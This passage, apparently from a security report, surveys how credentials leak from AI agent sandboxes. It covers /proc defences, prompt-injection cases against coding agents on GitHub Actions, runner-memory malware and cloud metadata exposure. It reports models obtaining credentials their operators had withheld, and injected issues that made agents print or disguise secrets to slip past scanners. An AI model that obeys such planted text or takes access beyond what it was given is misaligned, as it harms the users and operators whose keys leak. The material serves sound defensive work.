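GitHub's *Propose file I/O interception to protect /proc/PID/task/TID/environ* (2026) describes such a change for the same agent project. The container gets a new /proc that lists only its own processes. Before any user code runs, the set-up code gives up the capability it needed to do this. The container keeps /proc because the Java and .NET runtimes need parts of it, though leaving it out would be simpler.

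The new /proc hides processes outside the container but leaves those inside visible to one another. Secret Digger found secrets in processes inside the container. A namespace therefore helps only if the process that holds the secret is outside the container.

#### Non-dumpable processes

A program can set its own dumpable flag to 0. The kernel then denies other processes of the same user access to the program's environ and mem files and stops producing core dumps for it. According to *proc_pid(5)*, root also becomes the owner of the program's files in /proc. The kernel documentation names ssh-agent as a program that does this. This suits a control process that must share an account with the code runner, because it takes one system call and no redesign.

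The main weakness of the non-dumpable flag is timing, because the kernel checks permission when a process opens a file, not at each read. Secret Digger opened a test program's environ file before the program became non-dumpable. Afterwards, it could not open the file again but could still read from the one it had already opened. According to Espe, all the access checks for mem also happen at opening, which suggests that the same would hold there. The control process should therefore set the flag before the code runner starts. It must do so again after every restart, and any helper program it launches needs to set its own flag. A caller with CAP_SYS_PTRACE can read the process even when the flag is set.

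#### Hidden /proc entries

An operator can restrict access to the process folders in /proc by mounting it with the *hidepid* option. According to Ubuntu's *proc(5)* manual page, the default value of 0 lets everyone open every process's folder, though checks on individual files still apply. A value of 1 stops users from opening the contents of other users' process folders, and 2 also hides those folders.

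No `hidepid` value hides a user's processes from that same user, so the option is useless when the control process and the code runner share an account. When they have separate accounts, the kernel already blocks `environ` and `mem`. `hidepid` then adds protection for less sensitive files, above all `cmdline`, which contains the command that started each process. Any user can read `cmdline` by default, so a token passed as a command-line argument is visible to other accounts. Not passing tokens this way is a better remedy than `hidepid`.

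#### Fewer capabilities and system calls

Removing CAP_SYS_PTRACE from the code runner ends its exemption from steps 2 to 4. This doesn't affect reads between processes of the same user, which never needed the capability. Providers should still remove it, along with the power to change users, because each gives an attacker who becomes root more power.

Many sandboxes also use *seccomp*, a kernel feature that filters system calls. Tako VM's *Security Analysis* (2026), a code sandbox's review of its own weaknesses, explains that seccomp can block ptrace and process_vm_readv, a call that copies memory directly from another process, but cannot block environ alone. Programs open environ with the same system call they use for ordinary data files, and seccomp cannot filter that call by file name. Security modules such as AppArmor and SELinux can restrict particular files, and Tako VM plans to add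 such rules. However, the rules have to cover every path to a file, and Secret Digger found more than one path to the same environ.

Tako VM also advises developers to put secrets in read-only files or a secrets service instead of environment variables. This keeps other programs from accidentally inheriting the secret and keeps it out of environ. A read-only file doesn't protect the secret if the hostile code runs as the user who is supposed to read the file.

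#### gVisor

gVisor is a program from Google that handles the system calls of sandboxed software itself, so that most of them never reach the host's kernel. It has to imitate Linux closely enough for ordinary programs to work, and that includes its own version of /proc. Tako VM calls gVisor its strongest available defence against leaks through /proc. That is fair for information about the host, which gVisor's version of /proc doesn't show. It is much less convincing for secrets that belong to processes inside the sandbox.

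gVisor once had no mem file at all, which is why Espe's logging library failed there. Espe then wrote one. gVisor's *task.go*, a source file in a version from July 2024, provides environ, maps and mem for every process in the sandbox, so a reader who relies on the old gap would be mistaken. The permissions differ from those of Linux. Only the owner can open mem, but the file permissions on environ and maps let any user read them. In a version from December 2022, gVisor's *task_files.go* checks whether the caller may trace the target before it opens mem, and makes no such check for environ.

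If current gVisor releases still combine these two behaviours, a separate user account would protect the control process's memory but not its starting environment. On ordinary Linux, it would protect both. An operator should test the release in use by trying to read a harmless marker in one user's environment from another account. Mondoo's *CVE 2025 2713* describes another weakness in gVisor's separation of users. A process ran with root-like permissions until it first created a child process, which let unprivileged users open restricted files.

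#### Combining them in the running example

The company with the data-analysis assistant would do best to ask for a combination of these defences. The control process would start first, under its own user and group, fetch its session token over the network instead of receiving it in its environment, and make itself non-dumpable. The code runner would start only after that, in its own process namespace, with a fresh /proc and no capabilities. An attacker who controlled the Python code would then need a flaw in the kernel or the control process to get the session token. The forwarded token would be as exposed as before, and the company can protect it only by keeping it out of the sandbox.

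## Recorded cases of agents and malware reading secrets from processes

Security researchers have extracted secrets from coding agents several times by getting them to read `/proc/<pid>/environ`, which holds the environment variables a process started with. Reads of `/proc/<pid>/mem`, which gives access to a process's live memory, are publicly reported less often, and most of those reports involve malware that uses no AI model. The difference matters for defence because Yama's default setting restricts reads of `mem` but not of `environ`.

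Many of these cases took place on GitHub Actions, which runs jobs automatically when something happens in a software project, such as a developer submitting a change or a stranger reporting a bug. Each job runs on a *runner*, usually a temporary virtual machine. Microsoft notes that a runner may receive cloud credentials, publishing tokens and keys for outside services along with the project's code. Developers designed these jobs to run fixed scripts, but some now use them to run coding agents on text that anyone can write.

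### Environment reads through Claude Code's GitHub Action

Anthropic's GitHub Action lets projects use Claude to review changes or sort bug reports. The harness runs on the runner and needs an Anthropic API key to call the model, so the runner always holds at least one secret.

By default, the action ignores requests from people who lack permission to change the project. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) that this check made an exception for GitHub Apps, automated accounts that anyone can create. An attacker could use such an account to post an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project, and one of the action's two modes would pass it to Claude. RyotaK wrote an issue that Claude mistook for an error message with recovery steps. Claude followed the steps and ran a shell command that printed its own environment, which included the harness's secrets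 because the harness had launched the command.

Anyone who had two of the variables could request an identity token for the job and exchange it for a token with write access to the project's code. Anthropic ran a similar job on the action's own repository, so an attacker could have put malicious code into the action and into every project that used it. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing requests from GitHub Apps by default.

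RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example configuration allowed any outsider to trigger Claude. Several rounds of fixes and bypasses followed between February and April. One fix removed secrets from the environment of the programs that Claude Code launches. In February, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration in Cline, another coding agent.

Microsoft's threat-intelligence team discovered that the environment clean-up covered shell commands but not Claude Code's file-reading tool. When outsiders could trigger the action, shell commands ran in a separate Linux sandbox with a cleaned environment. The file-reading tool ran inside the harness process, whose environment still held the API key. Linux lets a process inspect itself, so the kernel allowed Claude to open the harness's own environ file with the tool. Separate user accounts would not have prevented this, because the same process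 held and read the key.

Microsoft tested the flaw in a lab with Anthropic's protection switched on. The researchers planted instructions, disguised as routine work, in the kind of text that outsiders can post. Claude opened the file and printed the key in a slightly altered form, which got past the model's caution and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets. The experiment shows that an outsider could have obtained the key, but Microsoft reports no theft by this route.

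Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model probe the runner for an hour, but it found nothing useful. They found the flaw only after they gave the model the source code and directed its search. They told Anthropic on 29 April. On 5 May, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, in which the file-reading tool refuses to open some sensitive files in /proc.

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, attacked the same pipeline in several rounds. Novee presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, along with flaws in Google's and OpenAI's coding agents. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single untrusted GitHub issue was enough to compromise an automated workflow.

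In the first round, Meged found that a shell command Anthropic had approved in advance could launch any other program. Anthropic's 23 checks for dangerous patterns missed it because the command looked harmless. Anthropic then removed most shell access. In the second round, Meged used a command that Claude Code approved automatically because it could only read files. Claude Code confined some such commands to the project's folder, but not this one, so Meged could read the environment. The job's summary page then displayed the secrets.

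Anthropic closed that output channel but did not block the file read. It had told Meged that it never meant the folder limit as a security barrier. In the last round, Meged got secrets out through a tool for fetching web pages. He told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*) that this channel involved no connection to an attacker's server and left no logs.

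### Blocking a path and removing the secret

In response to Microsoft, Anthropic left the key in the harness and blocked access to the files that would reveal it. Anthropic could not simply have deleted the key, because the harness needs some way to authenticate its calls to the model. Blocking files is a quick fix, and Anthropic shipped this one within six days.

The approach is weak because developers have to anticipate every tool and path that leads to the secret. Anthropic restricted some file-reading commands but overlooked another that did the same thing. It also removed secrets from the environment it passed to shell commands, but another tool could still read the original environment. RyotaK reports finding around 50 separate ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands, so there is little reason to think the published bypasses are the last.

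Meged argues that paying a bounty for each bypass makes this worse, because the vendor can treat each one as an isolated bug and consider the matter closed. Meged also says that Anthropic treated Novee well and that each patch closed the specific hole. Novee builds tools for automated attack testing, so it benefits if people believe vendors' patches are not enough. But RyotaK and Microsoft reached the same secrets by different routes, which supports Meged's view of this pipeline.

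Google's action for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, removed secrets only from the environment of the child process that ran commands and kept them in the parent process. The child could still open the parent's environ file in /proc, so Meged could recover everything that Google had removed. Gemini CLI also did not enforce the operator's restrictions on which commands the agent could run when commands were executed. The resulting advisory has the maximum severity score of 10. Google described its fix as an update to the trust model, and Meged prefers that name as an acknowledgment of a problem with the design.

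Removing a secret works if no process that the agent can inspect or control still holds it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design in which the agent calls the model through a proxy, so the agent need not hold the key. An attacker who finds a new way to open environ then gains much less. Blocking a path takes less engineering and is a sensible emergency repair, but after several rounds of bypasses in one product, it would be unwise to treat a list of forbidden files as the main protection for a valuable key.

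### Environment reads in GitHub's agent container

Several reports from April 2026 describe Secret Digger's discovery that GitHub's agent container blocked direct memory reads but not reads of environ. Two of them, GitHub's *Same-UID /proc environ exposes AWF token-bearing variable metadata* and *Same-UID /proc environ exposes token-like workflow variable across process boundary*, concern a variable called AWF_ONE_SHOT_TOKENS.

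According to GitHub's *feat* (2026), the record of the code change that introduced the variable, it contains a list of the names of other variables to protect, rather than the tokens its name suggests. The reports therefore establish that processes could read one another's environments, but not that any token leaked.

The variable is part of a protection that GitHub calls one-shot tokens. The first time a program requests a protected token, a small library returns the value and deletes the variable, so later requests return nothing. This works against code that reads the variable in the normal way, but it may not work against code that opens environ, where the original text can remain.

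Secret Digger also tried to read the environment of process 1, which ran under another user, and got nothing. GitHub's own threat assessment lists a weakness here, since tokens stay in that environment for about five seconds while the container starts. GitHub rates an attack during that time as unlikely but serious. The separate user account is a good reason to consider it unlikely, provided that none of the agent's code runs as root during start-up.

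Secret Digger suggested passing a secret directly to the one program that needs it, which would reduce the number of copies, and adding an automated test to warn developers if the gap reappeared. The agent also proposed hidepid, which would not have closed this gap because the processes shared a user. The reports do not record a fix.

### Environment reads during ordinary work

A coding agent can also open other processes' environments when nobody has attacked it. *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads. 256 Succeeded. Codex*, by the company grith, reports a small experiment from March 2026. grith asked Claude Code 2.1.72 and OpenAI's Codex CLI 0.113.0 to add input checks to part of a small web service. Both ran on an ordinary Ubuntu machine, while the diagnostic tool strace recorded which files they and their child processes opened.

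Claude Code tried to open the environ files of 752 processes and succeeded with 256, all of which belonged to the current user. These processes included Firefox, Slack and the program that manages the desktop's stored passwords. In a second run, it tried 756 and succeeded with 254. Codex opened none. Both agents completed the task correctly.

The experiment recorded that Claude Code opened the files, but not what it did with the contents, so the results are not evidence that a secret reached the model or left the machine. grith says that nothing malicious happened and that Claude Code was looking for the variables its user had set in the terminal. A child process automatically inherits its parent's exported variables, so grith is wrong to add that a program launched from a terminal on Linux has no other way to get them. Claude Code also opened the files that give each process's status and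 command line, as a tool that lists running programs would. It may have been looking for an editor or another session, but the trace does not show why it opened the files.

grith was about to launch a product that intercepts system calls like these, so it had a commercial reason to publish a startling number. The number also comes from one small task on one machine. In grith's *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times*, the company tested a much later version, Claude Code 2.1.250, so nobody should assume that current versions still behave as the March one did. The zero for Codex needs a similar qualification. grith's *Wait* describes a later Codex session in which code inside Codex's own execution engine did nothing but read files for four and a half minutes, which grith found suspicious enough to investigate.

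The finding is still useful to people who run agents on their own computers, because an attacker who steers a desktop agent could reach, among other secrets, the starting environment of every ordinary program the user has open. An alarm triggered whenever an agent opens another process's `environ` file would also have gone off hundreds of times during a harmless edit.

### Malware that reads runner memory

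Attackers have stolen tokens from live memory on GitHub's runners. In March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP took over trivy-action, a popular GitHub Action that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Projects usually choose a version of an action by its label, and anyone with write access to it can silently move a label to different code. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* reports that the attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels to a malicious version. Projects that used those labels ran the attackers' code the next time their jobs started.

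The program first read the environ files of the runner's processes and kept variables whose names suggested they held secrets. On Linux machines hosted by GitHub, it then became root and found Runner.Worker, the process that carries out the job. It copied that process's memory using the maps and mem files and searched the copy for the format in which the runner stores secrets. On companies' own machines, it searched the disk for passwords and keys instead. It encrypted what it had found and sent it out, then ran the genuine scanner so the job appeared to succeed.

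According to Snyk, the memory read worked because GitHub decrypts a job's secrets while the job runs and keeps them in the runner's memory, and because its hosted runners let any step of a job become root without a password. Running Runner.Worker under a separate account would not have stopped the theft, because any step could still have become root.

Aqua Security, which makes the scanner, removed the malicious files. CrowdStrike advises projects to identify an action by the hash of its exact code rather than by a label, because an attacker can point a label at different code. Both measures make it harder for hostile code to get onto a runner, but neither limits what the code can read once it is there. About four days after the first attack, Sysdig saw an identical stealer in an action from Checkmarx, another security company. Sysdig suspects that the attackers got in with credentials stolen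 through Trivy.

On 11 May 2026, another piece of malware, Mini Shai-Hulud, used the same kind of memory read to publish software. Its target was TanStack, a set of widely used JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) and other accounts of TanStack's own investigation allow a fairly complete reconstruction:

1. The day before, the attacker proposed a harmless-looking change to the project. A badly configured job ran the attacker's code with more privileges than an outsider should have.
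2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the project's jobs shared.
3. When the maintainers accepted unrelated changes, the release job loaded the cache and ran the malicious files.
4. The malware found Runner.Worker and read its memory through maps and mem, as Appwrite relates. It took an identity token, which the package registry npm accepts as proof that a job may publish for a project.
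5. It used the token to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes.

Developers adopted these identity tokens partly to avoid keeping long-lived publishing passwords. The design worked in this respect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes TanStack as saying that the attacker stole no npm tokens. But a short lifetime offers little protection when malware uses the token immediately from the same machine.

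Outside researchers noticed the packages within about 20 minutes. TanStack admits that detection might have taken much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. The project then removed the unsafe job configuration, emptied its caches and tightened its controls on publishing. By then, the packages had already stolen credentials from machines that installed them. OpenAI found that the attack had reached two employees' devices and taken a limited amount of credential material from code repositories.

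Neither attack required an AI model. Snyk and Appwrite both trace the technique to a similar attack on an action called tj-actions in March 2025. The cases matter for agents because Claude Code's action and others like it run on the same machines. An attacker-directed agent that can run shell commands on a runner with password-free root access can do what the malware did. Memory reads should be easier to notice than environment reads, since StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for runners, says that no normal job has a reason to read another process's memory.

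Vendors don't always distinguish memory reads from environment reads. iron.sh ran the Trivy malware on its own virtual machine and reports that the malware worked normally but stole nothing of value. This is encouraging for designs that keep real secrets off the machine, although iron.sh was testing its own product. In the published log, a read of environ triggered a rule named for memory access. An operator who relies on such labels could conclude that a tool detects memory reads when it has only detected environment reads.

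### Memory reads that a model began itself

Anthropic reports several cases in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) in which earlier versions of the model obtained credentials and other resources that the company had deliberately withheld, including by inspecting process memory. Anthropic counts a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions, but gives no separate rate for memory reads.

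Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems and gained root on at least one of Hugging Face's machines. The article does not mention process memory, and the secrets could have come from files or a secrets service, so it is unclear whether the incident belongs in this category.

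### The gap in evidence about managed code interpreters

None of the cases above involves hostile Python in a managed code interpreter reading the control process's memory, which would be the most relevant case for the data-analysis assistant in the running example. The environment reads took place on build runners, in GitHub's agent container and on a desktop computer. The malware read memory on build runners with root access, and Anthropic's card does not describe the machines on which its model read memory.

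MITRE ATT&CK's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), part of a widely used public list of attack methods, gives five examples of malicious software or password-stealing tools that take credentials from memory. They include TeamPCP's stealer and Mini Shai-Hulud, but no AI agent. Bernard found nothing valuable as root in Copilot's sandbox, but this is weak evidence of safety because the published findings concern files and logs.

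The lack of published cases has several plausible explanations. Control processes in chat products may hold no valuable tokens, so a successful read would give a researcher little to report. Researchers may also have concentrated on sandbox escapes, which bug-bounty programmes reward, while running code inside the sandbox is often out of scope. Providers can also test their own products without publishing the results.

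A provider could test a particular release with little effort by putting one harmless marker in the control process's starting environment, generating another in its memory after start-up, and trying to read both from the code runner. The provider should run the test first as the ordinary user and then as root, because the runner attacks used privileges that a test run only as the ordinary user would not cover.

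## How tokens reach the sandbox and who can read them there

How a credential enters a sandbox largely determines which code can read it. The service that issued the credential usually sets how long it works, and deleting the sandbox doesn't revoke it.

| Route | Code that can read the credential | How long it usually works |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The program that receives it, programs it launches and often other processes of the same user | Until someone revokes it, if it is an ordinary API key |
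| Configuration file | Any process whose user may open the file | Until someone revokes it, if it is an ordinary API key |
| Address of a Git remote | Any process whose user may open the repository's settings file | From an hour to indefinitely, depending on the kind of token |
| Forwarded user token | The code meant to use it, and any code that runs in its place | Often about an hour, but longer if a refresh token comes with it |
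| Provider's session key | The control process, and the model's code if the two aren't separated | Until the session ends or the provider revokes it |
| Role credentials from a metadata service | Any code that can reach the service's local address | Hours, with fresh ones available while the machine runs |

### Variables, files and Git remotes

Developers often put keys in environment variables because most software libraries look for them there. They also use configuration files, such as a project's `.env` file or the AWS credentials file in a user's home folder.

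A *Git remote* is the saved address of a server's copy of a code repository. A harness can put a token in this address so that the agent can download private code without a login prompt. Git then stores the address and token as plain text in the repository's settings. Later code can read the token there, even if the agent needed it for only one download, and a routine command that lists the remotes prints it. The harm depends on the kind of token. GitHub's tokens for installed apps expire after an hour, while a personal access token can last for months and may give access to every repository its owner can access.

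#### Leaks from agent skills

*Agent skills* are packages of instructions and scripts that people download to equip an agent for a task. The scripts often run with the same access as the harness, including access to its variables and files. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often skills expose credentials.

The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. Keyword searches and code analysis reduced the sample to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran these in containers with Claude Code and supplied fake keys through environment variables, configuration files and command-line arguments. Each skill ran three times on its normal task and three times on material containing planted instructions. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

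The reviewers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 437 of these careless and 83 malicious. The most common channel was program output, through which 394 skills leaked. Typically, a developer had printed a token while testing and never removed the print statement. Because the model reads this output, anyone who can get the model to repeat earlier text may obtain the token. One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token and a *refresh token*, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

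Other careless practices were less common. The study found credentials written into the published files of 107 skills, while 77 skills passed credentials in exposed places such as command-line arguments or web addresses. Only five skills left them in by-products such as command histories, temporary files or Git settings, so it offers little evidence about tokens in Git remotes.

The 3.1% could understate how common careless handling is, because the code analysis didn't follow secrets from one variable to another. However, it includes cases in which a token reached only the model and an attacker would still have had to extract it. Chen and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the affected skills leaked during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with their test results. In those tests, 237 of the 520 skills leaked in at most one of three normal runs and qualified because they leaked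 under attack. The sample comes from a single marketplace and doesn't account for how many people use each skill.

### Tokens that act for a user

When the Python code in the running example presents the employee's forwarded token, the file store checks that the token is valid and then applies her permissions. It cannot detect whether she or an attacker wanted a particular file.

Most such tokens also have *scopes*, which limit the kinds of operation they allow. A scope might permit reading files but not deleting them. It usually doesn't restrict the token to the two spreadsheets she asked about, so hostile code can use the token to open every file she can, including those in folders that colleagues shared with her years ago.

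A *delegated token*, also called an "on behalf of" token, lets an agent act for a user without receiving the user's original token for the service in question. The usual method is OAuth token exchange, an internet standard known as RFC 8693. In the example, it could work as follows:

1. The employee signs in and receives an access token for the assistant.
2. The company's app sends this token to the harness with her request.
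3. The harness presents the token to an authorisation server and asks for another one for the file store. It can also present proof of the agent's own identity.
4. The server decides whether this agent may act for her and, if so, issues the new token.
5. The agent uses the new token at the file store.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a similar arrangement for its AgentCore platform. AgentCore checks the user's incoming token, issues a workload token that ties the user to the agent, and can later exchange tokens to reach an outside service.

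Delegation can limit the damage from a stolen token, because a token issued only for the file store should not work at the company's email service. If the token identifies both the employee and the agent, the store's records can show that the agent made the request. The standard also allows *impersonation*, in which the new token looks as if the employee were acting directly, so the records no longer show the agent's involvement.

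However, the standard doesn't require the new token to have less access than the old one. If the server grants the agent all of the employee's file permissions, hostile Python can use the delegated token much as it could use her original one. It can also copy the token if the harness places the token in the code runner. A company can prevent this copying by keeping the token in a credential broker outside the sandbox.

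Token exchange also saves users from approving each service separately. AWS presents this as an advantage, but it gives users fewer chances to notice an unexpected request. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the company added a portal in September 2026 where users review the access an agent requests before it proceeds. This helps if the request itself looks suspicious, but a request for permission to "read files" doesn't show how many files the agent will open.

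### A provider key that the code may read

A program that connects a sandbox to its provider also needs a credential. In one OpenAI service, developers can supply their own sandbox and run a program called the executor in it, which receives commands from OpenAI and returns the results. The executor authenticates with an *environment key*, much as the control process in the running example uses its session token.

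OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that agent-generated code can read the environment key. OpenAI accepts this and limits the key to connecting environments to the service. Developers keep a more powerful application key, which can start sessions and call models, outside the sandbox.

This is a sensible way to handle a credential that must be stored where hostile code may run. A thief could still try to use the key to connect another machine, and the harm would depend on what work OpenAI's service then sent to that machine. OpenAI advises developers to revoke keys when necessary, so a stolen key could still work after the sandbox is gone.

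The sandbox company E2B describes this slightly differently in its guide to a preview version. The developer creates a key that can only list the available models, and no other credential enters the sandbox. An attacker would gain far less from either arrangement than from an ordinary API key.

The protection covers only this key. OpenAI warns that agent-generated code can read any other secret a developer adds to the environment, even one from a secrets manager. OpenAI also says that agents that share an environment share its files and credentials.

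### Metadata services and tricked requests

Cloud machines often get credentials from a *metadata service*, which answers requests at a local address. The customer chooses a role with certain permissions, and the service supplies temporary credentials for that role and replaces them regularly, so developers don't have to copy permanent keys onto each machine.

Other machines cannot reach the local address, but an outsider may be able to trick a program on the machine into making the request. Suppose a web application fetches pictures from any address a user supplies. If an attacker supplies the metadata address, the application fetches the role's credentials and displays them. This kind of attack is called *server-side request forgery* (SSRF).

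AWS introduced a stricter version of its metadata service in 2019 to counter it. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains the procedure:

1. A program sends a PUT request, a type of web request normally used to store data.
2. The service returns a secret token that lasts for up to six hours.
3. The program includes this token in a header of each later request for metadata or credentials.

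AWS calls this a session token, but it is unrelated to the control process's session token in the running example, so it is called a *metadata token* below.

Most SSRF flaws let an attacker choose the address of a request but not its type. The vulnerable application sends an ordinary GET request, which the metadata service rejects. An attacker who can add headers still needs a valid metadata token to put in them. The AWS service also rejects token requests that contain an `X-Forwarded-For` header, which proxies usually add, and by default the reply containing the token cannot leave the machine.

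These protections don't stop hostile code that is already running on the machine. AWS notes that software gets its own metadata token, and the attacker's Python can do so as easily as the customer's program. The token shows that the caller can make a particular kind of request from the machine, but not that it is trustworthy.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore runs agents and their tools in *microVMs*, small virtual machines, each started for a single session. A customer can attach an *execution role*, the cloud identity that the code uses to reach other AWS services. AgentCore obtains temporary credentials for the role, and a metadata service inside the microVM supplies them to any code that requests them.

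These credentials consist of an access key ID, a secret key and a temporary token. A program signs its requests with the secret key instead of sending the key, so the credentials are not quite a bearer token. But the metadata service returns all three parts together, and a thief who copies them can sign requests from another computer.

#### A filter that did not protect the role

AgentCore's Code Interpreter, which runs code for agents, has a network setting called sandbox mode. AWS originally described it as complete isolation from outside networks. The cloud-security company Sonrai Security tested that description in *Sandboxed to Compromised* (2025) and found that code in this mode could still read files from S3, Amazon's storage service, by making ordinary requests to it. The researchers reasoned that the credentials for the interpreter's role must therefore be somewhere inside the microVM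 running the code.

The researchers' first attempts to query the metadata service failed because AgentCore rejected any code containing either of two strings associated with the service. The filter checked only the code's text, not the requests the code made when it ran, so they sent the same request from code that contained neither string, and the service returned the role's credentials.

The researchers copied these credentials out of the sandbox and used them to contact an AWS service that the sandbox could not reach. Sandbox mode restricted where the code could connect, but AWS did not apply that restriction to the credentials. A role that looked almost harmless inside the microVM could therefore be much more useful to an attacker outside it.

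AWS told Sonrai Security that access to the metadata service was expected and that customers were responsible for the permissions they gave the role. This is a reasonable account of the design, since legitimate code needs the credentials too. But the promise of complete isolation may have encouraged customers to attach powerful roles, and the filter may have made it seem that AWS was protecting the credentials.

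After the report, AWS published much clearer guidance in *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. AWS now warns that any code or person operating inside the virtual machine can get the role's credentials, whatever network setting the customer has chosen. It also advises giving the role no more privileges than the tool's users have. Otherwise, a user with few permissions could gain the role's broader permissions by running a short program.

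#### Missing metadata tokens

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reported a related problem to AWS in November 2025. AgentCore's metadata service answered plain GET requests without requiring a metadata token. Unit 42 considered this serious for AgentCore Runtime, which hosts the customer's agent program. Outsiders are not supposed to run code there, but an SSRF flaw in the agent could have given them the agent's credentials. In Code Interpreter, which is meant to run arbitrary code, a token requirement would only have made an attacker send one more request to get the token.

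Since 14 February 2026, AWS has given only the stricter version to accounts new to these services and to newly deployed agents in older accounts. The browser and code-interpreter tools support both versions by default, apparently only in accounts that had used the services before. Customers can set an older runtime to reject the weaker version, as AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* describes.

The metadata also contained a credential belonging to AWS, a *presigned URL* that AgentCore used to upload service logs to Amazon's own storage. A presigned URL is a web address with a built-in signature that lets anyone who has the address perform a specific operation. Unit 42 found that this one appeared to allow uploads to only one location, and AWS confirmed that the exposure was intended. Like OpenAI with its environment key, AWS had left a credential readable and relied on its narrow permissions.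 Unit 42 also reported that code in sandbox mode could send data out through name lookups, so AWS no longer describes the mode as completely isolated.

#### Four ways into the same design

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes four AgentCore products that expose role credentials in this way. One of them, Harness, provides a ready-made harness for agents.

| Product | How a caller can run code or control the machine | Is an execution role required? |
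|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Sends a shell command, which runs as root beside the agent | Yes |
| Harness | Sends the same kind of shell command | Yes |
| Code Interpreter | Opens a session and submits code | No |
| Custom Browser | Opens a session and controls the browser remotely | No |

For Runtime and Harness, an attacker needs only one cloud permission to run the command on an existing machine, provided that they can identify the machine and it accepts callers with AWS identities. Machines set to accept only outside login tokens reject the command. AWS's ready-made "full access" policy for AgentCore includes the permission, so administrators may have granted it without realising what it allows.

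An attacker with more permissions, including the right to assign roles to AWS services, can create a new machine and choose its role instead of being limited to roles already in use.

In the browser route, requiring a metadata token did not protect the credentials. Browser security rules would stop a web page, even a malicious one, from sending the necessary PUT request on its own. But BeyondTrust controlled the browser from outside the microVM and could alter its requests below the level where those rules apply, so the metadata service returned a token and then the credentials.

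A customer can avoid the exposure in Code Interpreter and Custom Browser by creating them without a role, because the metadata service then has no role credentials to return. This would suit an agent that only does calculations on files the harness gives it. Runtime and Harness don't have this option.

Tests by researchers at BeyondTrust and Sonrai began with someone who had permissions in the customer's AWS account, but prompt injection can expose the same credentials if the agent runs code on a machine with a role. The reports don't describe any thefts from customers.

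#### Roles that open too much

In the second part of its research, Unit 42 examined the role that AWS's starter toolkit automatically created for new agents. The role gave an agent access to resources throughout the customer's account, not just its own. The agent could read other agents' memories, run code in every code interpreter and download every container image (a packaged copy of a program and its files).

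To read a particular agent's conversations, an attacker needed both the memory permission and that memory's identifier. The researchers used the role to download another agent's image and found the identifier in a file inside it. An attacker could then have read the agent's memory or planted false information there. Access to the code interpreters was a separate danger, because each can have its own role with permissions the first agent lacks.

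AWS told Unit 42 that these automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system", and gives customers similar advice about the policies its command-line tool creates. The warning is useful, but customers can easily leave a default in place after a trial when it works immediately.

Giving an agent narrower credentials for each task doesn't fully solve the problem either. According to AWS, an agent can request temporary credentials with fewer permissions than its execution role. But hostile code can still get the role's original credentials from the metadata service, so customers have to limit the role itself. In October 2026, AWS added a way to restrict each session that shares a role to its own data.

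In August 2026, AWS introduced Instances, an alternative to microVMs that runs agents on larger machines in the customer's own account and lets several agents share one machine. AWS warns that any code on the machine can read the role credentials of every agent there. An attacker who takes over a low-privilege agent could therefore use the role of a more privileged one. AWS advises against running agents with different permissions in the same session.

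### Google Vertex AI Agent Engine

Google's Agent Engine, part of its Vertex AI platform, also gives agents an identity through a metadata service. By default, this identity was a *service agent*, an account that Google creates and manages so its service can reach the customer's resources. Customers could easily overlook the account because they didn't have to create it.

In Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026), researchers deployed an agent with a malicious tool. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool requested the service agent's credentials from the metadata service and returned them. The researchers could use these credentials to read every Cloud Storage bucket in the customer's project.

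The credentials also gave access to some of Google's own resources. The researchers downloaded container images from private Google repositories that ordinary customer accounts could not open, and found the names of others they had not known about. In the Google-managed project that hosted the agent, they found deployment files that revealed more internal storage locations. They tried to open one of these but lacked permission.

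The token's scopes, which customers couldn't edit, covered an even wider range of services, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. By default, the token couldn't read employees' email, because Google requires both a suitable scope and a permission for the account, and the service agent had no permissions for those services. Unit 42 still calls the scopes a structural weakness because they wouldn't limit access if an administrator later granted such a permission.

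In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of XM Cyber reached the same service agent from a different starting point. They used an account that could update an existing agent to replace one of its tools with malicious code. The credentials they obtained could read users' chat sessions, the agent's memories and stored files. The account they started with did not need permission to read any of these.

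They also found that in Ray on Vertex AI, a service for running large computing jobs, a user with read-only access could open a root command line and obtain another service agent's token. That service agent's permissions were too broad and included creating tokens for other accounts, but the stolen token's narrow scopes prevented this serious attack. The token could still read and change data in several storage services.

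Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" and passed their report to its product team. After Unit 42 reported its findings, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can reach. It also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Google confirmed that the service agent could not alter the images used in production.

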